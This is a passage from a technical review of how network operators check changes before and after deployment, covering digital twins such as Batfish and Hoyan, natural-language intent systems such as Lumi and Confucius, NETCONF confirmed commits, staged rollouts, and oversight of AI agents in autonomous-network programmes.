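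A better remedy is to check a fixed set of invariants on every change, whatever the agents decide. Checking that emergency calls always get through shouldn't depend on whether a planner includes that test when moving a summary route. Auge and colleagues argue that running every possible check takes too many resources, and that a small standard set misses faults specific to a change. That is a good reason to add the agents' tests to the standard set, but not to replace it.

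Batfish can also compare the paths of all possible packets before and after a change and list every difference, so nobody has to guess where the fault might be. Someone still has to separate the intended differences from the accidental ones. The comparison covers only the link conditions in the two snapshots, so it would miss a broken backup path unless the test also took down the main one.

### When the twin is wrong

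Even a complete set of tests can give the wrong result if the twin doesn't match the network. Aether updates its graph periodically, so if a link fails or an engineer changes a router by hand after the last update, a candidate change can pass every test on an outdated graph. Rereading the live state just before the change, as Huawei's system does for delayed approvals, would leave less time for such mismatches to arise.

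An up-to-date twin can also misrepresent how a device behaves. Krentsel and colleagues compared Batfish with emulated routers on a network of three routers in a line. Batfish reported that the middle router couldn't reach the first, but the emulated routers connected. The results differed because Batfish ignored an interface's address that came before the configuration line allowing the interface to have one. The manufacturer's software accepted the two lines in either order.

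That error would have caused a false alarm, but the opposite error could lead to approval of a change that breaks the network. In a larger trial, Google tried to load 1,500 configurations from its live network into Batfish, and all of them failed because they used features Batfish didn't support.

Aether's developers also had to extend Batfish, adding support for several features, including route summaries and the exchange of routes within the protocol involved in the routing loop. These features were at fault in the two incidents, so the results show what the twin can find once developers have modelled the relevant behaviour, and the next incident may involve a feature they have not added.

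Emulation avoids many of these gaps because it runs the manufacturers' own software. At Google, one manufacturer's router sent an unusual but valid message that crashed the routing software on another manufacturer's router. A model that assumes both products follow the standard can't predict that crash. Krentsel and colleagues therefore let emulated routers work out the routes, then use Batfish to check every packet against those routes. Their method still misses faults in the physical chips, and a single run can miss timing faults. Aether's developers plan to add emulation but hadn't added it for the evaluation.

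Radio twins need correction too. In *OpenTwin* (2026), a twin built only from inferred settings had a median error of 14–35% in its performance measurements, and continuous calibration against the network reduced this to 3–7%. The arbiter from Almohammedi and colleagues stops relying on its twin when the twin's error grows. The NGMN Alliance has also called for twins to be validated.

### Alibaba's Hoyan and other twins in use

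Since 2018, Alibaba has used a digital twin called Hoyan to check changes to its global network. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with more than 2,000 routers and billions of traffic flows. Hoyan calculates the routes and traffic that would result from a planned change, then compares them with requirements that engineers have written in a formal language. These might require that all routes stay the same after a software upgrade, or that no link becomes overloaded after a traffic change. If the planned change would violate a requirement, Hoyan gives a specific route or flow as a counterexample.

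Hoyan originally checked only whether routes and packets reached their destinations. Once it was preventing most reachability faults, overloaded links became one of the main causes of incidents after a change, so Alibaba began adding traffic calculations in 2020. Overload is also the fault on the narrow path in the four-router example.

To catch errors in the twin, Hoyan calculates the current state of the network every day and compares the result with measurements from the live routers, and engineers investigate any mismatches. The latest version of this comparison uncovered 16 previously unknown differences between manufacturers' products. The comparison can't test behaviour that hasn't yet occurred in the live network, such as a rare failure, but it gives Alibaba regular evidence about how far to trust the twin. Aether's published evaluation includes no comparable check.

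Hoyan handles on the order of a hundred requests a week and prevents on the order of ten incidents a year, according to Yuan and colleagues. They say it helped reduce the share of network incidents caused by misconfiguration from 56% to 5%. These percentages don't show how much the total number of incidents fell, and other improvements may have contributed to the drop. They are still much stronger evidence than two replayed incidents. The main drawback is that engineers have to write the requirements precisely, a task Aether gives to language models.

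Operators also use twins after something has gone wrong. *A Composable Emulation Framework for Whitebox Switches* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers used emulated switches to troubleshoot 97.5% of 203 issues in a production network in one year.

AI agents may eventually take over some of the work of keeping a twin's model accurate. In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (August 2026) had a coding agent add three missing features to a formal checker. After each attempt, software compared the checker's routes with those from a trusted reference, and the agent corrected the differences. A second agent kept inventing harder tests. Each feature cost between $19 and $42, and the final versions passed every test. In one case, the agent followed the written standard until the tests revealed that the reference applied two rules in the opposite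 order.

The reference was an emulated network for only one of the three features and Batfish for the other two, so on those the agent would have copied any mistakes Batfish made. Protogeros and colleagues also acknowledge that passing tests is weaker than a proof, and that they can't tell whether the second agent has found every fault or just failed to find the rest. They reply that hand-written models don't come with proofs either.

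## Turning an engineer's plain-language request into checkable policy

A formal check can show that a candidate change meets a written policy, but not that the policy is what the engineer wanted. Alibaba's engineers write Hoyan's formal requirements themselves, while other systems use machine learning to translate a plain-English request into a formal version. This translation is the recognition step of the intent lifecycle. Later checks may not catch a mistake made here, because they assume the formal version is correct.

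### Sixteen readings of one request

Suppose an engineer at a university types "block social media for students during exams". The network needs a rule that gives a definite answer for every connection c, for example:

block(c) = who(c) ∧ where(c) ∧ site(c) ∧ time(c)

The rule blocks a connection when all four conditions are true. The request doesn't fully specify any of them, and it doesn't mention a place.

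| Condition | Narrow reading | Broad reading | A connection that only the broad reading blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Devices logged in with a student account | Everyone except staff, since students can use the guest network | A guest in an exam hall opens Instagram at 10:00 |
| Where | Exam halls | The whole campus | A student in a dormitory opens Instagram at 10:00 |
| Site | Instagram, TikTok and similar networks | Those plus YouTube and WhatsApp | A student in an exam hall opens YouTube at 10:00 |
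| Time | Hours when an exam is in progress | The whole two-week exam period, day and night | A student in an exam hall opens Instagram at 20:00 |

Two readings of each condition give 2⁴ = 16 policies, and a formal check could confirm that the network enforces any one of them. Other readings are possible. "Students" might mean only those sitting an exam that day, and "block" might or might not include cutting off connections that are already open. None of the 16 policies affects phones using mobile data instead of the campus Wi-Fi. If the university wants to prevent cheating, this gap may matter more than any of the differences between readings.

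Bilal and colleagues list imprecise objectives among the errors that can lead language-model agents to make changes that disrupt service. Misunderstandings were usually harmless when people only asked software questions about a network, but they become dangerous when the software can also act on its interpretation.

### Lumi and the Nile language

The best-documented early system is Lumi, a chatbot for managing campus networks, which Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues (2021) present in *Hey, Lumi! Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Network Management*. It predates the current generation of language models. A small neural network reads the request in both directions and labels the words that name a group of people, a place, a service, a time or other relevant details. It has to distinguish phrases that look alike, such as "block traffic from YouTube", where "YouTube" is a service, and "block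 traffic from the dorms", where "the dorms" is a location.

Lumi then assembles the labelled words into a statement in Nile, an intermediate language that resembles English. The exam request would look roughly like this:

```
define intent exams:
    for group('students')
    block service('social media')
    start date('2026-12-07')
    end date('2026-12-18')
```

Lumi shows the statement to the engineer for confirmation. If the engineer rejects it, Lumi prompts them to identify the words it missed and their types, adds the corrected example to its training data and retrains its model from scratch. Lumi translates the statement into instructions for the network only after the engineer confirms it.

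An earlier paper on Nile, *Refining Network Intents for Self-Driving Networks* (2020), explains that an intermediate language separates understanding a request from deploying it, which lets the engineer give feedback. Jacobs and colleagues add that people can often understand a sentence in a language they couldn't write in, so confirming a Nile statement takes less skill than composing one.

The words that make Nile readable can also be ambiguous. The statement above specifies the dates, but it repeats "students" and "social media" from the request. Lumi replaces such names with network addresses only after the engineer has confirmed the statement, using information that someone entered during setup. An engineer who wants to leave YouTube available could therefore unknowingly approve a statement that blocks it.

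### How well Lumi understood requests

Jacobs and colleagues tested Lumi on 200 requests. They wrote 150 themselves and took the other 50 from network policies on the websites of US universities. After training on three quarters of the requests, Lumi labelled the rest with a precision of 99.2% (the share of its labels that were correct) and a recall of 96.9% (the share of the labels it should have found that it did find).

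To test learning, the team presented 50 new requests one at a time and added the correct labels whenever Lumi made a mistake. Eight of the 50 needed a correction in the first run, and about 20% did across 30 repetitions. Most of the mistakes were again omissions, which tend to make a policy broader. If Lumi misses "dorms" in a request to inspect traffic for students in the dorms, the university inspects all its students' traffic.

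Some omissions make a Nile statement invalid. Every statement needs a target, so if Lumi missed "students" in a request to block social media for students during exams, it would have to prompt the engineer for one. Start and end times are optional, so if Lumi missed "during exams", the statement would still be valid and would block social media permanently.

That mistake is plausible, because Lumi had the most trouble with times in a study of 26 people, including campus network engineers, graduate students and university faculty. Each participant had five tasks, such as blocking a website for students in the labs and slowing traffic to some servers from 4pm to 7pm. Most completed at least four, but Lumi's trouble with times kept some from completing all five.

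Participants confirmed 89.5% of Lumi's statements at once. They accepted another 5.7% after giving feedback and rejected 4.8% even then, so feedback solved only just over half of the problems. One participant asked to limit students in the dorms to "10GB maximum download per week". Lumi didn't recognise the phrase because it had learned only "10GB per week". When prompted for help, the participant described the missing words incorrectly. Jacobs and colleagues suggest clearer prompts and sanity checks on users' answers, which seem necessary in a system that trains on those answers.

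In the study, 88.5% of participants said they would use Lumi alone or together with ordinary configuration commands, which suggests that they found it convenient. The study is weaker evidence about safety, because people can confirm a statement that is wrong. To measure how reliable confirmation is, researchers would have to plant errors in some statements and count how many people approve those statements.

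### What a verifier loop adds

General-purpose language models no longer need a training set for each network. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) describes an agent meant to let people without specialist knowledge configure a network through conversation. The agent runs on GPT-4o and uses YANG as its intermediate language, a standard way to describe which settings a device has and which values each one can take.

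The agent first retrieves the relevant parts of the network's current state and discusses its plan with the user. A second model writes the settings in YANG, and an ordinary program checks the syntax. If the program finds an error, the agent sends the error message and the relevant documentation back to the model for another attempt.

Lin and colleagues surveyed engineers at a large networking supplier to obtain realistic requests. They ran 13 of the requests three times each on a small data-centre network, for 39 outputs. Without the checker, 33% of the outputs had valid syntax. With it, the agent repaired 87.5% of the errors within five rounds. Experts then judged that 77% of the verified outputs could be deployed without errors, which corresponds to 30 of the 39.

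| Setup | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Syntax checker, but no information about the network's current state | 0% |
| Current state described in words, no checker | 33% |
| Current state as raw configuration files, with checker | 46% |
| Current state described in words, with checker | 77% |

The first row shows how much a request leaves unstated. Without the current state, the model invented details every time. It also did much better when it first described the retrieved configuration in words.

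The loop more than doubled the share of correct outputs, but the checker only tests the settings' syntax. Judging from the repair figures, 34 to 36 outputs ended up with valid syntax, so roughly five were valid but wrong. Their errors included inconsistent addresses, devices left out of the change, and filters with no rule to deny traffic. Without its deny rule, the exam policy would pass the syntax check but block nothing.

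Lin and colleagues also repeated Lumi's task with GPT-4o, giving it a single example in the prompt. A syntax checker corrected all the errors in 195 of 200 Nile statements within eight rounds. On the 50 university policies, however, only 8% of GPT-4o's statements matched the correct one exactly, compared with 22% for Lumi. Under a looser comparison that allows for synonyms and capital letters, the two scored 76% and 73%. Valid syntax is therefore a poor guide to whether a system has understood a request. (Lumi's labels scored far lower here than in its own evaluation, so the two teams probably trained or scored it differently.)

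These results have two limits. The 13 requests came from engineers and specified settings device by device, such as connecting a certain port on each switch, so they were much more precise than a layperson's request would be. The experiment also left out the conversation with the user, so the 77% doesn't include the benefit of exchanges like the one in a sample dialogue, where the agent proposes a range of addresses and the user asks for a different one.

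Models newer than GPT-4o would probably do better, but invented details and inconsistent structure are still common when language models translate complex requests in several steps, according to *RAG-driven Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Task Decomposition for Beyond 5G Auto-Configuration* (Sarıdaş, Salan and colleagues, 2026). Even a perfect translator couldn't tell from the words alone whether "social media" includes YouTube, so it would have to notice the ambiguity and ask.

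### Confucius at Meta

Meta uses Confucius, a system of several language-model agents, to manage its own networks. All three developers of the accessible-control framework also worked on Confucius. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Confucius represents each management task as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier step.

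For the exam request, such a graph might begin with two separate steps, one to look up the addresses students use and one to look up the addresses the social networks use. A third step would write the filter once both lists were ready, and a fourth would validate it. Splitting the task makes a wrong translation easier to trace, because an engineer can inspect the list of social network addresses before it becomes a filter.

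Confucius retrieves stored information to supplement the models' memory and provides standard building blocks for exchanges between people and models. It validates critical operations with Meta's existing tools. It also has its own validation framework to prevent regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work.

By the time of the 2025 paper, Confucius had been running for two years and supported more than 60 applications. That is far more practical experience than Lumi or the accessible-control framework has, and it shows that engineers at a very large company find such a system useful. But the number of applications doesn't measure how often the agents misunderstood a request. What the applications do also matters, because Bilal and colleagues find much stronger evidence for assistants that only read data than for systems that change configurations.

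### Catching a wrong translation

An operator can read the formal statement back to the engineer in plain words, show examples of traffic that two readings would treat differently, check the statement against standing invariants, or compare it with existing intents. Each method catches different mistakes, as the table shows for the exam request.

| Mistake | Reading back | Example traffic | Standing invariants | Existing intents |
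|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software drops "during exams" | Caught, if the engineer notices the missing dates | Caught by an example from after the exams | Missed | Missed, unless an intent allows social media at other times |
| "Social media" includes YouTube, which students need for recorded lectures | Caught, if the text lists the sites | Caught by an example with YouTube | Missed, unless one covers lectures | Caught, if an intent allows the lectures |
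| The filter blocks an address that a social network shares with the online exam system | Missed, because the list of sites looks right | Missed, unless an example uses the exam system | Caught, if one protects the exam system | Caught only if an intent covers the exam system |
| The list of student accounts is a year old | Missed, unless the text gives the list's date | Missed, unless an example uses a new student's account | Missed | Missed |

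Lumi's confirmation step is a simple way of reading a policy back to the engineer who requested it. It would work better if the text replaced names with what they refer to, for example "blocks these 14 sites for 11,400 student accounts, everywhere on campus, from 7 to 18 December". The text should always say when the policy ends, even if it only says "with no end date", because those words are easier to notice than a missing line. An ordinary program should generate the text from the formal statement, because a language model that has seen the original request might repeat it instead of describing the policy.

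*Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (2025) describes Xumi, a system for writing traffic filters. Xumi keeps a table that links everyday names to address ranges and to the routers that serve them. It shows engineers the names for review and generates filter rules from the output they approve. The table needs frequent updates to match the current network, and an engineer who reviews only the names can't tell when an address range is out of date.

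*A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, a draft by Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026), would standardise both the data that people and agents exchange and the workflows that enforce human oversight. A common format could make it easier to show every engineer the same details before approval.

**Example traffic.** For two candidate policies, a program can search for a connection c such that

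block₁(c) ≠ block₂(c)

If the policies block exactly the same connections, they are equivalent and the engineer doesn't need to choose. Otherwise, the program shows a connection that the policies treat differently and asks whether the network should block it. Each of the four example connections in the table of readings tests only one condition, so four yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of the sixteen policies.

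Someone who has never seen a filter can answer these questions. This helps when the engineer is passing on a request from the exam office, which is better placed to decide whether a student may use Instagram in the evening. However, the program can only distinguish between readings it has generated. It could ask a language model for several translations and compare them, but if all of them left out the time limit, no example would reveal the omission.

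**Standing invariants** catch dangerous translations, whatever the engineer meant. The university could require that students can always reach the exam system. All sixteen readings might satisfy this rule, in which case the method can't choose between them. But it still works when the engineer approves the wrong statement.

*MeshAgent* (Zhou, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) also uses invariants during translation. It extracts rules specific to a type of task from sample requests, then uses them to guide the language model and check its output. The team argues that real requests are too varied and unpredictable for methods that need large sets of training examples. The rules consistently improved accuracy in three network management applications and a user study with industry professionals. Rules drawn from samples can miss requirements that the samples don't involve, so an operator would still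 want to write the most important invariants itself.

**Existing intents.** Lumi's developers added a check for contradictions in Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trust for Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Networking*. They call these contradictions "ambiguities", and define one as a new intent and a deployed intent that can't both hold in any state of the network. The check looks for six kinds of evidence:

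- The two intents affect overlapping paths through the network.
- They apply at overlapping times.
- Their bandwidth or other service requirements are incompatible.
- One reverses the other, as "block" reverses "allow".
- They use different words for the same thing.
- One covers a subset of the other, as BitTorrent is a kind of peer-to-peer traffic.

A classifier combines this evidence to predict whether the intents conflict. If it predicts a conflict, Lumi asks the engineer which intent to keep. After training on 10,000 artificial pairs, the classifier reached a precision and recall of about 89% on similar data. The team then paired published policies from the same university and labelled nine of the 213 pairs as contradictory. On these pairs, the classifier's F1 score was 0.947. The score fell to almost 0.8 on a set of 1,221 pairs that also matched policies from different universities.

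In their 2021 paper, the team reported that a classifier had flagged nine of 213 pairs from the same policies as contradictory, and that most of the nine were harmless. How many are real contradictions depends on the definition. One type combined a weekly limit of 10 gigabytes with a daily limit of 5, and a network can enforce both. In a more serious case, a university allowed one kind of video conferencing on one web page and prohibited another kind elsewhere, so the outcome could depend on which rule took precedence.

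The check is fast, taking about 0.7 seconds on a laptop to compare a new intent with 49 existing ones. But once the software has replaced names with addresses and times, it can calculate whether two filters overlap instead of predicting it. A learned classifier is easier to justify for synonyms, where no exact calculation exists. The team accepts that the check gives up some precision to cover every type of contradiction in Nile, and that formal verification is still needed.

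## Staged rollout and automatic rollback

A candidate change can pass every check and still be wrong. The engineer may have approved a mistaken translation, the twin may have been out of date, or the change may violate an invariant that nobody wrote. Operators limit the harm mainly by applying the change to a small part of the network first and by having a device undo the change unless someone confirms it.

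### The confirmed commit

NETCONF is a standard protocol that lets management software configure routers and other devices. *RFC 6241* (Enns, 2011) defines it, including an optional feature called the confirmed commit. Suppose an engineer wants to add a filter to router R3 in the four-router network:

1. The engineer's software locks R3's configuration and edits the draft copy, which has no effect on traffic.
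2. R3 can validate the draft, which catches at least syntax errors.
3. The software sends a confirmed commit. R3 applies the draft, keeps the old configuration and starts a timer, set to 600 seconds unless the software chooses another value.
4. The engineer checks that the network still works.
5. If it does, the software sends an ordinary commit, which makes the change permanent. If it doesn't, a cancel command restores the old configuration at once.
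6. If R3 receives neither message before the timer runs out, it restores the old configuration by itself.

The last step restores access for engineers who have locked themselves out. Suppose the new filter also discards the management traffic that the engineer's software uses to reach R3. Nobody could then send a correction over the network, and after an ordinary commit someone might have to drive to the site. With a confirmed commit, R3 still has the old configuration and restores it automatically if no confirmation arrives in time. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes using the feature to recover lost access. The rollback works equally well when a program or an AI agent made the mistake.

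R3 also restores the old configuration if it reboots or if the session that made the change ends. Software that expects to lose its connection can attach a token to the commit. The change then stays in place when the session ends, and the software can confirm it from a new session.

The standard left unclear which state R3 should return to if software makes two confirmed commits in a row and confirms neither. An engineer pointed out in *Confirmed commit* (2013), a message to the standard's mailing list, that it could be the state before the first commit or the state before the second. The erratum *RFC6241 (3821)* specifies the state before the first.

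A confirmation shows only that the sender could still reach the device and found no problem in whatever it checked. A script that confirms immediately after committing protects against lost access and little else. At Optus, the engineers who misread the alerts would probably have confirmed the change.

### Field trials at AT&T

In a staged rollout, the operator applies a change to a few devices, compares their KPIs with those of a control group, and then either extends the change to more devices or undoes it. *A Composition Framework for Change Management* (Mahimkar, Andrade and colleagues, 2021) describes how AT&T does this. After laboratory tests, engineers try the change on a small part of the live network and decide whether to go ahead. The network-wide rollout then takes about two months for tens of thousands of base stations. If performance drops during the rollout, engineers halt it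 and either undo the change or patch the network.

The trial can be very small. Qureshi, Mahimkar and colleagues, in *Reflection*, give the example of 100 test sites among 10,000 base stations. They compare the 14 days before an upgrade with the 14 days after it, and count a station as degraded if

(median before − median after) / usual daily deviation > 3

If a station's median download speed falls from 20 to 18.5 megabits per second and its usual deviation is 0.4, the drop is 3.75 times that deviation, so the station counts as degraded.

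In a before-and-after comparison, the effect of a holiday or a storm can look like an effect of the upgrade. AT&T's later software therefore learns how the KPIs of the trial stations usually follow those of a control group, which might be neighbouring stations with the same hardware. After the upgrade, the software uses the control group's KPIs to predict what the trial stations' KPIs would have been without the upgrade, and compares the prediction with the measurements. Its results matched the engineers' judgement in all 60 cases they had labelled.

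Averages and totals can hide a fault, as the national count of emergency calls did at Optus. In one AT&T example, download speeds rose on one carrier frequency and fell on two others on the same day, so a combined figure could have hidden the drops.

The choice of trial sites also matters, because an upgrade can fail with only some combinations of settings, and Qureshi and colleagues found 747 combinations among 8,000 base stations. Engineers usually picked busy sites, where KPIs are steadier. *Reflection* instead allots 70% of the trial budget to sites that differ in as many features as possible, then uses the rest to investigate features that seem to cause trouble. On a year of data from a US operator, it identified the main causes of degradation by testing 1–1.5% of the stations.

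### Speed, false alarms and harm

Suppose an operator has 10,000 base stations that each handle 1,000 calls a day and drop 1% of them. A faulty update raises this to 1.2%. The operator installs the update on 100 stations and compares them with 100 similar stations. Each station's daily rate varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so after one day the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard deviation of

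0.5 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.07 points

This shrinks as more days pass. The operator undoes the update if the trial group is worse by more than a threshold. The table assumes that if a faulty update passes the trial, it reaches every station and runs for a day before engineers notice.

| Trial | Threshold | Harmless updates undone | Faulty updates missed | Average extra dropped calls per faulty update |
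|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 100% | 20,000 |
| 1 day | 0.10 points | 8% | 8% | 1,770 |
| 1 day | 0.05 points | 24% | 2% | 540 |
| 4 days | 0.10 points | 0.2% | 0.2% | 850 |
| 14 days | 0.10 points | almost 0% | almost 0% | 2,800 |

The lower threshold harms the fewest callers but rolls back a quarter of the harmless updates. A four-day trial nearly eliminates false alarms, with moderate harm to callers. A 14-day trial is too long for this fault, because it exposes customers at the trial sites to the fault for ten more days with almost no gain in accuracy. Long trials make more sense for smaller effects, or for faults that appear only at weekends. They can also harm users by delaying useful updates. If an update would prevent 1,000 dropped calls a day across the network, a 14-day trial would lead to nearly 14,000 more dropped calls than releasing the update everywhere immediately.

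Engineers could instead look every day and stop as soon as something seems wrong. But if they judged each day's figures separately against the 0.10 threshold, a harmless update would set off at least one false alarm in 14 days 68% of the time. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, address this problem for Uber's apps with a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks. It raises an alarm when the difference between the groups exceeds

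√( V(V + τ)/τ × (−2 ln α − ln(V/(V + τ))) )

Here V is the variance of the measured difference so far, α is the accepted chance of a false alarm over the whole trial, and τ is the size of the effect engineers expect, expressed as a variance. With α at 5% and τ at 0.04, the margin in the base station example is 0.21 points after one day, 0.15 after two and 0.11 after four. The faulty update would typically set off the alarm on the second day, and an update that raised dropped calls by a full point would do so on the first. A single test after one day would need a margin of only 0.14 points, but the margin here is wider because it allows for repeated checks.

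In Zhao and colleagues' example schedule, a feature reaches 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of users on successive days. Routers are harder to separate than app users because a router in a 1% trial can pass a bad route to routers outside it, so the trial may affect far more than 1% of customers.

*MANATEE* (2026) applies staged rollout and automatic rollback to xApps in open RAN. It shifts traffic gradually from the old version of an xApp to the new one and returns to the old version if the new one performs worse, produces errors or fails a health check.

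### How often operators undo changes

Large operators and cloud providers don't seem to publish how often they undo changes. The nearest figure comes from Mahimkar and colleagues, who report that AT&T certified only about 10% of its field trials for network-wide rollout. This suggests that the trials are hard to pass, but it isn't a rollback rate, because a trial can end for other reasons, such as the arrival of a newer software version.

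AT&T used the software to schedule more than 7 million changes in three years. At that volume, undoing one change in a thousand would mean about six rollbacks a day, which is a good reason to automate them. AT&T's example workflow for a software upgrade rolls the upgrade back automatically if the before-and-after comparison fails, but engineers decide whether to extend a trial to the whole network.

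### What rollback can't undo

Restoring a configuration doesn't reconnect an emergency call that failed an hour earlier, and it may not restore service. In AT&T's 2024 outage, the flood of phones trying to register again disrupted service for hours after engineers had reversed the change. Rolling back software can also lose what it has learned. *MANATEE* notes that xApps that have learned from weeks of measurements may need a way to transfer what they have stored between versions.

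Rollback can also remove other people's work. Suppose a program makes a confirmed commit on R3 at 14:00, and an engineer adds a route for a new customer at 14:05. If the program doesn't confirm by 14:10, R3 restores the configuration it had before the commit, which removes the customer's route. Enns strongly recommends locking the configuration to prevent this. The lock blocks other people's changes while the timer runs, so a long timer can delay urgent work.

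A confirmed commit works only if the device can still run its own recovery software, so it can't help a router that no longer starts after a bad upgrade. Ordinary rollback also needs a connection to the device. AT&T's automated upgrades failed a couple of times because the management connection failed, and engineers had to intervene manually. Mahimkar and colleagues concluded that operators need "out of band access", a separate way to reach a device when the normal one fails.

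Two control loops can keep undoing each other even when every rollback works. At the railway station, rollback would restore the old handover offset each time handovers failed, but the station's cell would then fill up and load balancing would change the offset again. The operator needs a limit on repeated attempts, after which the software stops and alerts an engineer.

### Staying safe during the update

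As with Statesman's two switches, an update can be unsafe even if the final state is correct. Bilal and colleagues therefore require the invariants to hold throughout:

I(xₜ) = 1 for every t from 0 to T

where xₜ is the state of the network at time t, T is the end of the rollout, and I equals 1 when all the invariants hold.

Suppose the link between R3 and R4 has been under repair, so R3 sends traffic for service B back to R1, which forwards it through R2. The link now works, and the operator wants R1 to send B's traffic to R3, and R3 to send it straight to R4. The operator can safely change R3 first, but if R1 changes first, the two routers will send B's packets back and forth in a loop.

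The order matters for rollback too. Suppose R3 makes its change at 02:00 and R1 at 02:01, both as confirmed commits with ten-minute timers, and the engineer forgets to confirm either. R3 goes back to its old route at 02:10, but R1 keeps sending it traffic until 02:11, which creates the same loop for a minute. With an eight-minute timer, R1 would revert at 02:09, before R3, and avoid the loop. A confirmed commit covers only one device, so engineers have to set the timers themselves to get a safe order.

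*Snowcap* (Schneider, Birkner and Vanbever, 2021) describes a program that, like the planner Smoothie, searches for a safe order. It tries an order, identifies the commands that cause a violation and avoids that order in the next attempt. It finds a valid order within a few seconds, even on large networks, and keeps the number of traffic shifts low. A planner like this could fill the gap in Statesman's updater.

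When no order of updating the routers is safe, a two-phase update has them store both the old and new rules. Once every router has the new rules, the routers at the edge start marking incoming packets with the new version number, so each packet follows one set of rules from start to finish. The routers need enough memory for both sets during the change. Firewalls and similar functions complicate updates because they store information about earlier packets. *Efficient and Safe Migration of Network Functions Using Software-Defined Networking* (Liu, 2021) presents a way to coordinate route changes with moving such functions. Its method is inspired by causal consistency, a rule from distributed computing that keeps causes ahead of their effects.

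### From validation to recovery in the 2026 review

Bilal and colleagues combine these methods into a sequence for language-model agents that change networks. During validation, software checks the candidate change against policies and invariants and estimates its risk:

risk = α × blast + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)

Blast is how much of the network the change could affect, novelty is how far the change differs from those known to be safe, and coverage is how thoroughly the tests exercise the settings the change touches. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ and the highest acceptable risk. A change that breaks an invariant is unacceptable even if its risk score is low.

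An engineer asked to approve a change receives its exact details, its preconditions, the results of the checks, the rollout plan, the conditions that would trigger a rollback, and links to the evidence. Once the change is approved, the system applies it to a small part of the network and extends it only if the agreed measurements stay within their limits. If they don't, the system undoes the change and checks that service has returned.

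This design is sensible, but Bilal and colleagues propose it without evaluating it. They found 13 language-model systems for network or IT operations with published evaluations. Eight only read data, and five could propose or make limited changes. None of the evaluations covered the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

They also explain how such a test should report its results. In their hypothetical example, software carries out 40 trial rollouts and undoes 18 of 20 harmful changes and 2 of 20 healthy ones. The overall rollback rate of 50% is meaningless, because it depends on how many harmful changes the testers included. The useful figures are the 90% of harmful changes undone and the 10% of healthy ones. With only 20 harmful cases, though, the true detection rate could be as low as 68% at the 95% confidence level. As with Aether, false alarms would also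 make up a larger share of rollbacks in daily use. If 5% of real changes were harmful, about two thirds of rollbacks would be unnecessary at these rates.

Rollback may be enough for a change to a handover offset, but a change to a firewall or a central router needs thorough checks beforehand. The two methods also address different faults. A formal check can find a missing fallback route, and rollback can deal with a software crash that no model predicted.

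If a check before deployment and a staged rollout each caught 90% of faulty changes and failed independently, only 1% would get through both. Often they won't fail independently, because an engineer who forgets emergency calls when writing the invariants may well forget them again when choosing which KPIs to watch. Having different people write the invariants and choose the KPIs would make the same omission less likely.

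## AI agents in operators' autonomous-network programmes since 2024

Most of the language-model systems that Bilal and colleagues reviewed only read data. Operators now want more from AI agents, which use a language model to plan steps and call tools to reach a goal. In two years, agents have become central to operators' plans for Level 4, although most of those deployed on networks still advise engineers.

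### From translating requests to taking actions

TM Forum's November 2024 blueprint for Level 4 presented generative AI mainly as a way to translate a customer's request in ordinary language into a formal intent that the network could act on. The blueprint also included an early use in maintenance, where China Telecom was applying its own language model. By then, more than a dozen operators had pledged to aim for Level 4 in several domains between 2025 and 2027.

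According to Fierce Network, by March 2026 TM Forum was describing agentic AI, in which agents make and carry out decisions over several steps, as the main reason for a sudden advance towards Level 4. In November 2026, however, Pearce described operators as deploying agents to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions. Letting agents carry out decisions without people was still a longer-term ambition.

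### What operators have reported

China Mobile says that reaching Level 4 in its network operations centres, where engineers monitor and respond to faults, reduced its back-office maintenance workforce by more than 30%. It also says that faults and customer complaints take 30% less time to resolve on average. Fierce Network quotes these self-reported figures from TM Forum's progress report. They cover all the automation in the centres, so they don't show how much agents contributed. They also don't show how often the software made a wrong repair or which commands still need an engineer's approval.

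Winter Storm Fern cut power to more than a million US customers in January 2026. T-Mobile's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep as many people connected as possible, according to the company's chief technology officer, John Saw. Engineers could hardly have approved each adjustment individually, since at one minute each that would have taken 500 hours of work. Saw's figure doesn't show how many customers kept their service because of the adjustments. Fierce Network, which reported the figure, doesn't say what would have stopped a harmful adjustment. It uses "agentic" only for T-Mobile's vision of a future network, so the storm response may have relied on older kinds of automation.

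Telkomsel reported smaller gains from a trial of AI-driven predictive operations in eastern Indonesia. Repair times fell by 6%, and the amount of wireless traffic lost fell by 12.6%.

Telstra (2026) describes its system as agentic. The Australian operator developed it with Red Hat, Dell and Cisco and tested it in a live part of its telco cloud, the servers that run its network software. The system detected an unplanned outage and moved critical applications to healthy hardware within minutes, which had previously taken hours. Telstra calls this a proof of concept and reports on a single outage. It says the software gives staff recommendations, and according to Dell Technologies, engineers can question the agent before deciding what to do. The system may therefore act alone in some cases and advise in others. Moving an application between servers is a sensible first task for an agent, because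 the agent can usually reverse the move.

NBN Co's agent goes further. It applies its own fixes on a live network and can roll them back automatically, but it handles only one weather condition. Other AI on live networks does not use such an agent. For example, Orange Spain's trial in Madrid tested link adaptation, which must run much faster than a language model can.

### Telstra and Ericsson's design

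Telstra is also working with Ericsson on a more ambitious system. Their 2025 agreement provided for a laboratory and a series of demonstrations, according to Ericsson. Ericsson's *Industry perspective*, a 2026 paper with Telstra, describes a loop of four agents. The first gathers measurements, and the second finds the cause of a problem. The third generates remedies and selects the safest, and the fourth applies it and checks the result.

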